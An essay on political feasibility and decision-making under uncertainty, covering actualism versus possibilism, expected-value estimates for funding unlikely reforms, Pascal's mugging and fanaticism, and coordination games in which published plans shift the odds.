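A group of states may have no body that can try on behalf of them all. If a treaty needs six states, and each independently has an 80% chance of making a serious effort, the chance that all six do so is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Real states do not decide independently, because each one's willingness depends partly on what it expects the others to do.

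Estlund illustrates the problem with two doctors, Slice and Patch. A patient will die unless Slice operates and Patch then stitches the wound. If Slice operates and Patch does not stitch, the patient will die in agony. Each doctor is going to play golf whatever the other does. Slice should not cut, because nobody will close the wound, and Patch has no wound to close. Neither doctor seems to break a duty of his own, although together they could have saved the patient.

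Estlund calls this a "plural requirement". Each doctor must do his part if the other does, and it ought to be the case that both do, but this second requirement doesn't bind either doctor individually. The American and Soviet governments were in a somewhat similar position over atomic weapons in 1946. Together they could perhaps have put the weapons under international control, but neither could have done it alone.

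### Professor Procrastinate

In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, who has to take his own unwillingness into account when an editor invites him to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, but if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, although nothing will prevent him. Suppose accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5 because the editor can find a less suitable reviewer, and accepting without writing it is worth 0.

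Ethical possibilists say that Procrastinate ought to accept, because the best he can do, which is to accept and write the review, is worth 10. Actualists say that he ought to decline, because they compare what would in fact follow each answer, which is worth 0 if he accepts and 5 if he declines. The two sides can agree about everything he is able to do, but they disagree about whether writing the review is a relevant option when he answers the editor, given that he won't write it.

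The main objection to possibilism is that following its advice can produce the worst result. If accepting without writing were worth −1,000 instead of 0, possibilists would still say he ought to accept. They reply that he has an unconditional duty to accept and write, but also a conditional duty to decline if he is not going to write.

Actualism seems to let people escape duties by having bad characters. On this view, Procrastinate's laziness is the only reason he has no duty to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the more disturbing example of a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, but actualists must say that he ought to kill one person today.

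Possibilists can also be too lenient. The encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who could donate to charity tomorrow whether he spends this evening reading the philosopher Peter Singer or playing video games, but will donate only if he reads. Possibilists permit him to play because he could still donate afterwards, whereas actualists require him to read. In this case, actualists ask more of people with weak characters because they expect such people to prepare for their own failings.

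Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, think that what Procrastinate ought to do depends on which options are being compared. He ought to accept and write if the options are complete courses of action, but he ought to decline if the choice is only between accepting and declining. He can't do both, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their explanation of why he can still do everything he ought. If he accepted and wrote, it would be false that he would fail to write, so he would have had no duty to decline. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) agrees with them on how to evaluate his answer to the editor, but regards the further dispute about which options to compare as merely verbal.

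Securitists, such as Douglas Portmore, count as options only the courses of action that a person can secure by what he intends now. On this view, Procrastinate ought to accept if a firm decision today would lead him to write the review next month, and to decline if no decision he could make today would last. Michael McKinsey instead ranks duties, so that Procrastinate's primary duty is to accept and write, and his secondary duty is to decline. Philosophers have not agreed on any of these views.

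The example also treats Procrastinate's failure as certain. *Probabilism* offers an alternative for those who think free choices remain open until people make them. With the payoffs above, if he has a probability p of writing the review, accepting has an expected value of 10p, which is better than declining when p is above one half. Suppose p is 20%, but he could raise it to 80% by promising a colleague a draft by Friday. The expected value of accepting would rise from 2 to 8, so he should make the promise and accept.

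### A treaty that a state would sign and not enforce

Suppose a coastal state is considering a treaty to protect a fishery it shares with its neighbours. If it signs and polices its own boats, the fish recover, which is worth 10. If it refuses, the present weak quotas and the neighbours' patrols continue, which is worth 5. If it signs but does not police its boats, the neighbours withdraw their patrols because they rely on its promise, and the fish disappear, which is worth 0.

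A possibilist would say the state ought to sign, because it could enforce the treaty. An actualist who knew the state would not enforce it would say the state ought to refuse. The neighbours must separately decide whether to withdraw their patrols. Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, supposes that Procrastinate has an assistant who answers his invitations. Procrastinate's laziness does not cancel his own duty to accept and write, but an assistant who knows about it ought to decline for him. Similarly, even if the state has no excuse for breaking its promise, the neighbours should not withdraw their patrols merely because it has signed.

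One government often signs a treaty that its successor has to enforce. Some securitists think a person should treat later choices she can't control now as she would treat other people's choices. This seems a sensible rule for a government that may lose the next election.

People who draft treaties can also change what happens when a state fails to comply. Suppose the state has a 20% chance of enforcing this one, so that signing has an expected value of 2, compared with 5 for refusing. The drafters then add a clause that keeps the neighbours' patrols in place until the state has funded its own inspectors. If signing without enforcing is now worth 4, the expected value of signing is

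0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2,

which is slightly better than refusing. The state is no more willing to enforce the treaty than before. The clause does the same job as making a fare increase wait until drivers are paying the road charge, since it prevents partial adoption from doing the most damage.

### Judging a government, advising it, and choosing research

Someone judging the coastal state can blame it for failing to police its boats, since it could have done so. Brennan and Southwood argue that feasibility limits how a person ought to think about what she does much less than it limits what she ought to do. They discuss Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's example of Adams, who promises to meet Brown at six o'clock but goes at five to a cinema 65 minutes away. Once he is there, Adams can no longer keep the promise, so on their view he no longer ought to. But it can still be true that he should feel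 guilty about missing the meeting. Likewise, a government that sells its patrol boats can no longer enforce the treaty, but it should not think of its failure as excused.

An adviser has to consider what the state would do with her advice. The possibilist Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, they should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right. Feldman uses the case to show that the best advice may differ from what a person ought to do. An adviser who misled ministers this way would soon lose their trust. She could instead tell them that signing and enforcing would be best, but that they should not sign if they do not intend to enforce.

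*Making sense of feasibility constraints* argues that the leading accounts describe feasibility from an outside observer's point of view, but that guiding action requires the point of view of the person who has to act. Instead of saying "the council could do this", the mayor would need to work out which members she could persuade and what she could offer them.

Researchers choosing their own project should treat the council's reluctance as part of their circumstances. Even ethical possibilists treat other people's behaviour this way, because they ask what is the best the agent herself could do. So the planning team can't justify a year's work on the grounds that the council could adopt the reform if it tried. It has to ask what its work would achieve, given how the council and other possible users are likely to behave. It should also ask whether it would finish the design, since a team that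 would probably abandon it in October is in Procrastinate's position.

Other people's unwillingness can also strengthen the case for acting. In another of Enoch's examples, a bystander may not have to rescue a drowning swimmer if a lifeguard is on duty, but she must if she knows the lifeguard will not jump in. Likewise, the team may have more reason to study a reform if no other institute is willing to study it.

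### The value of a standard nobody will meet

Estlund's defence covers principles of justice but not practical proposals, so he has to explain why anyone should study a standard that no society will meet. He answers that people value higher mathematics and cosmology without expecting practical results from them, so usefulness can't be the only reason to want to understand something. He thinks understanding justice has a further value, because a person who cares about justice and understands what it requires responds rightly to the injustice around her, which is good even if she cannot change anything.

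He also argues that the higher standard comes first in a sense. Procrastinate has a duty to decline only because he will not write the review, whereas his duty to accept and write it does not depend on any such failure. Similarly, the neighbours need the patrol clause in the fishing treaty only because the state may not enforce its promise. Drafters who know that the clause stands in for the state's own enforcement can tell when it is safe to remove it.

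Political realists think that theory should begin with the people and institutions that exist. Bernard Williams, a leading realist, held that the first political question is how to secure order, safety and the conditions of trust. On this view, a theory that assumes everyone will comply leaves out much of the political problem. *utopophobia and other freedom beefs* (2009), a blog post about Estlund's earlier work, makes the milder complaint that his points about "ought implies can" are correct but too small to support the work's sweeping title.

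Enoch gives a more precise version of the realist reply. He grants Estlund's claim that "I'm not going to" does not excuse the person who says it, but argues that politics always involves more than one agent, and that one agent's likely failure can change what another ought to do. People may have a duty to be less partial to themselves, but a state still acts unwisely if it designs its institutions as though they already were. Enoch reports that Estlund agreed the two positions are strictly consistent, and he considers ideal theory a respectable answer to a different question.

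For policy work, Enoch's argument is stronger than Estlund's, because people who make a policy nearly always expect others to respond to it. Estlund's argument does support possibilist research into whether a car-free city would be good, since the answer is worth knowing even if no city ever tries it. It gives the team much less reason to spend months designing depots and bus routes, which is valuable mainly if somebody may one day build them or learn from the attempt to design them.

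## How to weigh an improbable gain

Researchers who doubt that a government will ever adopt their plan can still estimate what a year's work on it is worth. They need to know how likely a policy window is, how much a finished proposal would raise the chance of adoption in that window, and how much good the reform would do. Multiplying these gives the expected gain. They then subtract the cost of the work and any harm it does elsewhere:

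net value = w × (r − u) × B − C − S.

Here w is the chance of a window, r is the chance of adoption in that window if the proposal is ready, and u is the chance if it is not. B is the benefit of the reform, C is the cost of the work, and S is the expected harm from side effects.

### What the work adds

Suppose a foundation has $2 million to give, and two applicants each want all of it. One would design a national system of flood insurance, which would be worth $1 billion but which parliament would consider only after a serious flood. The applicant puts the chance of such a window at 10%. In that window, parliament would have a 5% chance of adopting flood insurance if officials had to draft it from scratch, and a 20% chance if a design were ready. The expected gain is

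0.10 × (0.20 − 0.05) × $1,000 million = $15 million,

or $13 million after the cost. The other applicant would help a ministry finish a reform of building permits worth $40 million, raising its chance of passing from 50% to 80%. That gains 0.30 × $40 million = $12 million, or $10 million after the cost. If these estimates are right, the foundation should fund the flood design, although parliament will very probably never use it.

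Even with the design, flood insurance has only a 2% chance of adoption, while the permit reform has an 80% chance. But these odds include the chance each policy had without the grant. Flood insurance already had a 0.5% chance, so multiplying the full 2% by $1 billion would credit the designers with $20 million instead of $15 million. The mistake would be larger for the permit reform. If it already had an 80% chance and the grant raised that to 85%, the grant would add only $2 million in expected value.

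The flood design has a narrow lead. It falls behind the permit reform if the chance of a window is below 8%, if a ready design raises the chance of adoption to less than 17%, or if the benefit is below $800 million. Smaller errors can also add up. If the window, the effect of readiness and the benefit are each 10% lower than the applicant thinks, the expected gain is about $10.9 million.

Side effects could also reverse the ranking. Suppose the flood project takes up the time of officials who would otherwise finish the permit reform, and cuts that reform's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. The expected loss is 0.10 × $40 million = $4 million, which reduces the flood design's expected value to $11 million before its cost, compared with $12 million for the alternative. Publishing a proposal may change what the public expects, which could count for or against it.

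The chance that a policy window will open is often the easiest factor to estimate. If floods have put insurance on the agenda once in the past 50 years, the chance that one will do so in the next five is about 10%. The effect of readiness is harder to estimate, because the studies of how often American policy proposals pass did not compare proposals that had a finished design with those that did not.

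The benefit depends on how long the reform would make a difference. Tarsney argues in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the value of trying to improve the distant future by moving the world into a lasting better state depends both on how long that state would last and on how long the worse one would have lasted otherwise. Suppose flood insurance is worth $50 million a year, and later parliaments have a 5% chance of abolishing it each year. It would last 20 years on average, which gives the $1 billion benefit. But if a country without flood insurance also had a 5% chance each year of introducing it on its own, early adoption would make a difference for only about ten years on average. The benefit would then be roughly $500 million and the expected gain $7.5 million, so the foundation should fund the permit reform.

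### Testing before committing

A funder does not always have to decide on the whole sum at once. Suppose another applicant wants $2 million to design a tax on empty homes. The tax is workable only if officials can tell from existing records which homes are empty, and the applicant thinks there is a 25% chance that they can. A workable design would be worth $6 million. If the foundation pays the $2 million immediately, it should expect to lose half a million:

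0.25 × $6 million − $2 million = −$0.5 million.

Now suppose the applicant can find out for $0.2 million, by checking a sample of records against visits to the homes. The foundation pays the remaining $1.8 million only if the check succeeds:

0.25 × ($6 million − $1.8 million) − $0.2 million = $0.85 million.

The gain of $1.35 million comes from the 75% chance of saving $1.8 million, not from any increase in the chance that the design works. Economists use the term "option value" for what it is worth to be able to decide after learning more.

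An imperfect test can still have option value. If it misjudges one in five workable designs and one in five unworkable ones, the foundation still expects to gain $0.37 million. But a test that approves everything is worthless, and so is one whose result the foundation would ignore. A funder who fears becoming as attached to a project as Hirschman's managers were could write the condition for stopping into the first grant.

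Staging also makes it cheaper to search among doubtful ideas. Suppose the foundation needs only one good housing design and has plenty of candidates like the tax, each with an independent 25% chance of being workable. It can test them one at a time until one passes, which on average will take four tests and cost $0.8 million. It will then spend $1.8 million on a design worth $6 million. The expected gain is $3.4 million, even though each candidate will probably fail.

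Some questions can't be tested cheaply. Stockholm had to build most of its congestion charging system before it could run a trial to find out whether residents would accept it.

### Dividing effort across scenarios

A team preparing for several possible futures should give each additional month of work to the scenario where it adds the most value, after multiplying that value by the scenario's probability. The first month's work on a problem usually adds more than the tenth, so the best plan often includes some work on an unlikely scenario.

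Suppose the planning team from the car-free city has a year to divide, in quarters, between two scenarios. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the council will consider only small changes, such as bus lanes, and a 20% chance that the council will become willing to consider the whole car-free plan. The table shows how much each successive quarter spent on a scenario would add, in millions of dollars.

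| Quarter spent on the scenario | Small changes only: value if it happens | Multiplied by 80% | Whole plan: value if it happens | Multiplied by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.80 | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The team should spend two quarters on each scenario, for an expected gain of $2.1 million. Spending the whole year on small changes would gain $1.48 million, and spending it on the car-free plan would gain $1.14 million. If the team could divide its time as finely as it liked, it would keep shifting effort until

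p₁ × m₁ = p₂ × m₂,

where p is the probability of each scenario and m is the value that the last hour of work would add if that scenario happened.

The best way to divide the team's time depends on how much work others have already done. If consultants have already done the equivalent of two quarters' work on bus lanes, the team's first quarter on them adds only $0.20 million in expectation. The team should then spend one quarter on bus lanes and three on the car-free plan, even though its view of the council has not changed.

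The rule can fail when a project has no value until it is finished. If the car-free design were useless before the fourth quarter and then worth $8 million, a team choosing one quarter at a time would never start it. Yet the finished design would have an expected value of $1.6 million, more than the team would get from a year of small changes. For work like this, the team has to compare whole programmes rather than single quarters.

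### Pascal's mugging

All these calculations assume that a small chance of a large gain can be worth more than a good chance of a modest one. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a guest essay on a website about utilitarianism, illustrates this with two charities. One is certain to save one person, and the other has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten people in expectation, although a donor who chooses it will probably save nobody.

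*On expected utility, part 2* accepts that "it was always a long shot" is little comfort after a failure, but argues that a predictable loss can still be worth risking if enough lives are at stake. It also recommends thinking of a small probability as a larger one that depends on a condition. The flood design is meant for the case where a flood opens a window. It raises the chance of adoption by 15 percentage points in that case, but by only 1.5 points overall.

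Many people who accept this reasoning at 1% reject it when the probabilities are far smaller. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) discusses Pascal's mugging, a case that Nick Bostrom published in 2009 and that grew out of discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. A stranger asks a passer-by for a little money and promises to use magic to give her a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. If she thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that he is telling the truth, paying him gains her 1,000 happy days in expectation. If she refuses, he can promise more. Unless her confidence in him falls fast enough as his promises grow, he will eventually name a prize that makes paying worthwhile.

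A common defence of maximising expected value is that it works best over many decisions. This fits the flood design well. A foundation that paid for 46 independent projects, each with a 1.5% chance of making the difference, would have about an even chance that at least one did. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people, when considering a long series of moral decisions, would prefer to maximise expected value consistently.

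This defence does not help with the mugger, because nobody will meet a quadrillion of them. Kosonen gives an example in which the long run counts against expected value. Every fifty years, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. If it lands heads, Satan will create an enormous number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer terribly until the next offer. The coin is so biased that it will almost certainly never land heads in 20 million tosses, but the prize is so large that each toss has positive expected value. Pascal accepts every time, and people almost certainly suffer for a billion years.

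### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that people should accept bets on improbable but enormous gains when they are choosing what is morally better. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability above zero and any modest gain, some finite prize is large enough that having that probability of winning it is better than getting the modest gain for certain. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or pay for research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson says his intuition favours preventing the death, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities.

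Wilkinson argues for favouring such gambles without assuming that people should maximise expected value. One of his arguments begins with saving one life for certain. Most people would accept a one-in-a-million risk of failure to save ten billion lives instead. They would then seem to have reason to accept another such risk to save a vastly larger number, and so on. After about 14 million trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If each trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements always leads to something better, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Wilkinson concedes that a critic might deny that every trade is an improvement.

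Wilkinson considers another argument, the Indology objection, much stronger. Suppose Anna rejects fanaticism, so she does not think some tiny chance of a vast gain is better than saving one life. She judges her options by the total value of everything that ever happens, including lives in the ancient Indus Valley, which she knows little about. If that total could lie almost anywhere, saving one life hardly changes the chance that it passes any particular level. With the right kind of uncertainty and a large enough prize, the long shot therefore gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level, and a better chance of reaching some, so Anna should prefer it. Yet she knows she would stop preferring it if archaeologists told her exactly how good those ancient lives were, whatever they had found. He thinks it is more absurd to hold a preference one would give up whatever one learned than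 to accept fanaticism.

The main reply to the Indology objection is that the same kind of argument also counts against fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, found that the general principle behind the objection, which forbids preferences that a person knows she would abandon if she learned more, is inconsistent with fanaticism. A restricted version of the principle does support fanaticism, but its defenders have to justify the restriction.

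### A paradox with no comfortable answer

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange looks very attractive. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

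Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of comparing such gambles must have at least one of three unwelcome features. It may be reckless and favour the final ticket. It may be timid and at some point reject an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight increase in risk. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives a milder example of each of the first two. The reckless person borrows £20,000 from a loan shark because a lottery ticket might win, and the timid person runs out of toilet paper because a car might hit them on the way to the shops.

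Timid theories usually hold that value has an upper limit or that people should be very averse to risk. Suppose a coin toss offers ten billion happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails, and ten billion happy years is already close to the limit. Raising the prize to 10⁸⁰ years would then not be worth one more second of misery, which is very hard to believe. Timid theories can also make the value of helping people here depend on how well life went in distant galaxies.

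Reckless theories face problems when prizes have no upper limit. Under these theories, a gamble can be better than every one of its possible outcomes, so a person who held it would regret playing it whatever she won. Given weak assumptions, the theories also imply that we should prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward for certain.

The strongest reason to doubt the paradox is that people may be unable to judge prizes this large. Beckstead and Thomas allow that this might explain away the intuition against recklessness. But it would then also be a reason to doubt the intuition that each of the devil's later exchanges is an improvement.

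### Ignoring very small chances

Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) proposes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. The passer-by could then keep her money. Monton argues that a person lives only once, and too briefly for her gains and losses to average out. Wilkinson replies that this is more convincing for choices about one's own life than for moral choices, because many people make moral choices and the results add up.

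The simplest version of the proposal gives different results depending on how finely a person describes the outcomes. If the car-free city has a 5% chance, planners could divide that chance among 10,000 street layouts, with an average chance of one in 200,000 each. A planner who ignored every layout for being too improbable would ignore the whole 5%.

Beckstead and Thomas therefore describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. A person arranges the outcomes from worst to best, sets aside the extremes at each end whose combined probability falls below the threshold, and compares the options on the remaining outcomes, using the extremes only to break ties. This avoids the problem with the street layouts, but makes the exact threshold absurdly important. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability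 just above it.

In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) lists further problems with ignoring improbable cases, including indifference between a small risk and a much smaller one. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for discounting such cases either gives fanatical verdicts itself or allows circular preferences.

Kosonen regards one kind of money pump, a series of trades that leads to a certain loss, as a particularly difficult challenge. Suppose a funder ignores chances below 1% and otherwise maximises the expected amount of money. He has a ticket that gives him a 1.2% chance of $1 billion if a fair coin lands heads. His overall chance is 0.6%, so he counts it as zero and pays $100 to exchange the ticket for one that pays $5 million if the coin lands heads. If it does, the original ticket's chance rises to 1.2%, above his threshold, and the ticket is worth $12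 million in expectation. He pays another $100 to get it back, so he has the ticket he started with and is $200 poorer. If the coin lands tails, neither ticket pays anything and he has lost $100. He could avoid the loss by making a plan before the toss and sticking to it, which is one of the replies Kosonen considers.

A funder who ignored chances below 3% could make a similar mistake in the flood example. He would refuse to pay for the design, because flood insurance has only a 2% chance of adoption even with the design. If a flood then came, he would wish he had paid, because a finished design would now give flood insurance a 20% chance.

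### Why 5% is not tiny

The naturalist Buffon suggested in 1777 that people could ignore chances below one in 10,000. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and does not worry about it. A 5% chance is 500 times as large, and even the flood design's contribution of 1.5 percentage points is 150 times as large, so someone can reject Pascal's mugging and still take both seriously.

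People sometimes treat probabilities of about 1% as zero. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and others in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He considers this plainly foolish, and most critics of fanaticism would probably agree.

One researcher's effect on a reform's chance of success can be much smaller than the chance itself. Suppose 200 people work on a proposal and together raise its chance by 1.5 percentage points. The average contribution is 0.0075 points, less than one in 10,000. If each applied Buffon's threshold to her own contribution, all 200 would stop and the 1.5 points would be lost.

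Whether a discounter must accept this result depends on what she discounts. If she ignores only improbable outcomes, she still counts the reform, because its overall chance is well above the threshold whether or not she helps. If she ignores improbable differences between her options, she gives her own work no weight. Kosonen examines whether people should consider what they achieve together, which would let the 200 researchers give their work weight. But it is unclear which group someone should count herself in. The mugger could tell the passer-by that she belongs to the group of everyone who ever receives such an offer.

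The problem is more serious for efforts to influence the very distant future. Longtermists think that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how it affects that future. Tarsney finds that on some plausible views of the world, the case for longtermism relies heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical gains. Kosonen argues in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that someone who ignores tiny probabilities should still be a longtermist. A city planner doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the case for the car-free plan depends on neither astronomical gains nor minuscule probabilities.

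### Estimates that nobody can check

A planner can check whether her 5% estimates are accurate. If she makes 200 of them, about ten of the events should happen. She would need many millions of cases to check one-in-a-million estimates this way. She could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without finding out, and her expected values would be wrong by the same factor.

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, recalls a point that Toby Ord and colleagues made about very low estimates: the chance that the argument for the estimate is flawed may be much larger than the estimate itself. Suppose a planner's preferred model gives a 0.1% chance of a window, but she has 10% confidence in another model that gives 20%. Her overall estimate should be

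0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%,

which is about twenty times what her preferred model gives. If she preferred the model that gives 20% and had 10% confidence in the one that gives 0.1%, her estimate would fall only to about 18%. Doubt about models therefore raises very low estimates far more than it lowers high ones.

Chappell concludes that even 1% confidence in a model on which the stakes are enormous can make the expected stakes large. He does not extend this to Pascalian muggers, whose claims he considers vastly less credible than such speculative models. He also allows that an equally credible chance of enormous harm could cancel the benefit, so a possibilist who uses his argument must look for ways her project could go badly wrong. In a comment on the essay, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that the argument does not answer critics whose probabilities are imprecise, because a slight reason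 to think a project good may not settle whether it does more good than harm.

Projects that win funding are also likely to be worse than they look, because the highest of many uncertain estimates is often too high. Adjusting both applicants' figures by the average errors in Flyvbjerg's infrastructure projects would leave the flood design ahead, because it would reduce both expected gains by the same proportion and raise both costs equally. The order would change if the flood estimate were less reliable than the other applicant's.

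Suppose the foundation knows from experience that its applicants' projects gain $5 million on average before costs, and that their true values typically differ from this by $4 million. It should then move each estimate towards $5 million, and move unreliable estimates further. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

average + k × (estimate − average), with k = s² / (s² + e²),

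where s is the typical spread of true values and e is the typical error. For the flood design, a typical error of $4 million gives k = 0.5, which reduces the estimate from $15 million to $10 million. For the permit reform, a typical error of $1 million gives k ≈ 0.94, which reduces it from $12 million to about $11.6 million. The permit reform is now the better choice.

The correction may be too severe if most possibilist projects gain nothing and a few gain a great deal, because bell curves rarely produce such extreme successes. A funder with records of earlier projects could look at the actual spread of results. Without records, it would be guessing at s as well as at the project's value.

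### Choosing without probabilities

Sometimes the evidence supports no probability at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities as one of the four main challenges to expected utility theory. Betz's *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016) guides policy analysts through what he calls deep uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities to the options' outcomes.

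When people treat all possibilities as equally likely, the probabilities they get depend on how they list the possibilities. If the list is "a window opens" and "no window opens", the chance of a window is one half. If the list is "a flood opens a window", "an election opens a window" and "no window opens", the chance is two thirds. Betz notes that most Bayesian statisticians seem to concede that all starting probabilities involve some subjective judgement.

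The maximin rule, which needs no probabilities, is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Under this rule, the foundation would keep its money, because either grant might achieve nothing. The rule would also exclude almost any other research. Betz cites Stephen Gardiner, who would apply it only when, roughly, people cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes if they choose otherwise. These conditions may hold for a technology that could poison a city's water, but they hardly apply to a grant.

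Another rule balances the best and worst cases. An optimism weight β between 0 and 1 gives each option the score

β × best case + (1 − β) × worst case.

After costs, the flood design gains $998 million at best and the permit reform gains $38 million. Both lose $2 million at worst, so the flood design ranks higher for any β above zero. It would still rank higher if its chance of success were one in a billion, so a funder who used this rule would favour whichever applicant promised the most.

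Often the foundation can decide without a precise probability. The flood design is better if the chance of a window is above 8%. If experts' estimates range from 12% to 20%, they don't need to settle on one. If the estimates range from 3% to 15%, the foundation should investigate the chance of a window before spending $2 million.

When even a range is unavailable, Betz recommends looking for options that do acceptably well across many possible futures. Suppose the planning team compares three projects and estimates each one's net gain in three futures, in millions of dollars.

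| Project | Council stays cautious | Council allows one car-free district | Council adopts the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single design for the whole city | −2 | −2 | 150 |
| Design that works district by district | 3 | 20 | 100 |
| Bus lanes | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The team could discard a project if another did at least as well in every future and better in some, but no project here meets that test against another. If the team insists on gaining at least $10 million whatever happens, it should choose the bus lanes. If it only wants to avoid a loss, it can choose the district design and keep the chance of a much larger gain. The method still requires someone to judge what is acceptable.

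Somebody also has to decide which futures to include in the table. Betz cites Sven Ove Hansson's point that this choice can matter as much as the choice of rule. Betz distinguishes possibilities shown to be consistent with what people know from those they have ruled out. Some ideas fall into neither group because nobody has checked them yet. If the team counts an unchecked benefit, such as a new kind of bus that halves the running costs, it should also count unchecked harms, such as shops leaving the centre.

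Even a careful table will omit something, as the managers of the Karnaphuli paper mill found when their bamboo flowered. Betz advises analysts to expect such surprises and allow for them when they compare policies. The planning team could hold back part of its budget until the first district has gone a winter without cars.

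## Whether hopeful proposals raise or lower the odds

Publishing a plan can change its chance of success, because people decide what to do partly by what they expect others to do. A funder who gives flood insurance a 10% chance of reaching parliament misses this effect if they treat that chance as fixed. Publication may raise the chance by persuading the people the plan needs that others will join in, or lower it by persuading them that somebody else is already dealing with the problem.

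### A game with two stable outcomes

The car-free city needs a bus operator that will order buses and a council that will close streets, and neither can wait to see what the other does. If both act, each gains 3. Whichever acts alone loses 1, because idle buses cost the operator money and stranded residents cost the council votes. Holding back is worth 0. If the operator thinks the council will act with probability p, ordering the buses is worth

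3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1,

which is above zero only if p is more than 25%. At 20% the operator expects to lose 0.2, so it holds back. At 30% it expects to gain 0.2, so it orders the buses. A credible plan that raises its estimate from 20% to 30% therefore changes its decision. If the plan does the same for the council, both act, and their estimates of 30% turn out to have been much too low. If both had stayed at 20%, neither would have acted, and events would have seemed to confirm their pessimism.

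Something like this happened in 2012, when investors feared that Spain might leave the euro and demanded interest rates so high that the fear could have come true. In July, Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and the bank then announced a programme for buying government bonds. The rate on Spain's ten-year debt fell from above 7% to a little over 5% by the end of the year, although the bank never bought any bonds under the programme. Investors believed the promise because the bank could create the money to keep it, which a planning team cannot do.

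A plan makes no difference to the operator if it raises the estimate from 5% to 15%, or from 40% to 50%, because neither change crosses the threshold. A plan does harm if it raises the operator's estimate without persuading the council. An operator that believes the chance is 30% when it is really 10% expects to gain 0.2 but loses 0.6 on average, and it will probably distrust the team's next plan.

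The payoffs matter as much as the beliefs. If the operator could gain 4 by holding back while the council acted, perhaps by running its old buses through emptier streets, holding back would be worth 4p. That is always 1 more than acting would be worth, so the operator would not order buses however confident it was in the council. In other situations, confidence discourages action. If two districts share a river and either could build a wall that protects both, a district that expects its neighbour to build has a reason to wait.

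Cooperation is more fragile in larger groups. If a treaty works only when all six states join, and the payoffs are the same as before, each state should sign only if it thinks the chance that the other five will all join is above 25%. A state that gives each of the others an independent 80% chance of joining should sign, because the chance that all five join is 33%, but at 70% each that chance falls to 17% and it should not sign.

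A proposal can also lower the threshold without making anyone more optimistic. If it included a guarantee from the council to cover most of the cost of idle buses, so that the operator lost only 0.2 by acting alone, the operator would order buses at any probability above about 6%.

### Acting on a hope without believing it

Philosophers usually separate hope from optimism. An optimist thinks the outcome she wants is more likely than not, but on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard account, a hopeful person need only want the outcome and think it possible. Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, thinks this account is too weak to explain why hope matters. He describes a stronger kind of hope, which means acting as if the outcome will happen, or has a good chance of happening, to avoid losing heart.

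Pettit compares hope to caution. A cautious homeowner who agrees a price of $100,000 with her builder may plan everything else as if the work will cost $110,000, even if she still believes the lower figure. This protects her from an overrun and spares her from changing her plans whenever the price of timber moves. Someone who hopes similarly plans as if the outcome she wants were more likely than she believes. Many people find a 10% chance of success so discouraging that they make little effort, which reduces the chance further. On Pettit's account, hope lets them give success "the 10 percent chance it really has", but does not raise the chance above 10%.

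Pettit thinks groups depend on this too, because members who keep guessing at one another's intentions will stop working together. They therefore publicly agree to act as if everyone will contribute. In the bus game, a joint signing could do more than a privately read report, because each side would see the other commit. It would still fail if signing required neither side to give anything up and both knew that.

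A city needs both hope and caution, although they call for opposite assumptions. When the planning team decides how carefully to draft the bus timetable, it could assume that the council will adopt the plan. But before selling its old depot, the operator should allow for the possibility that the council will refuse.

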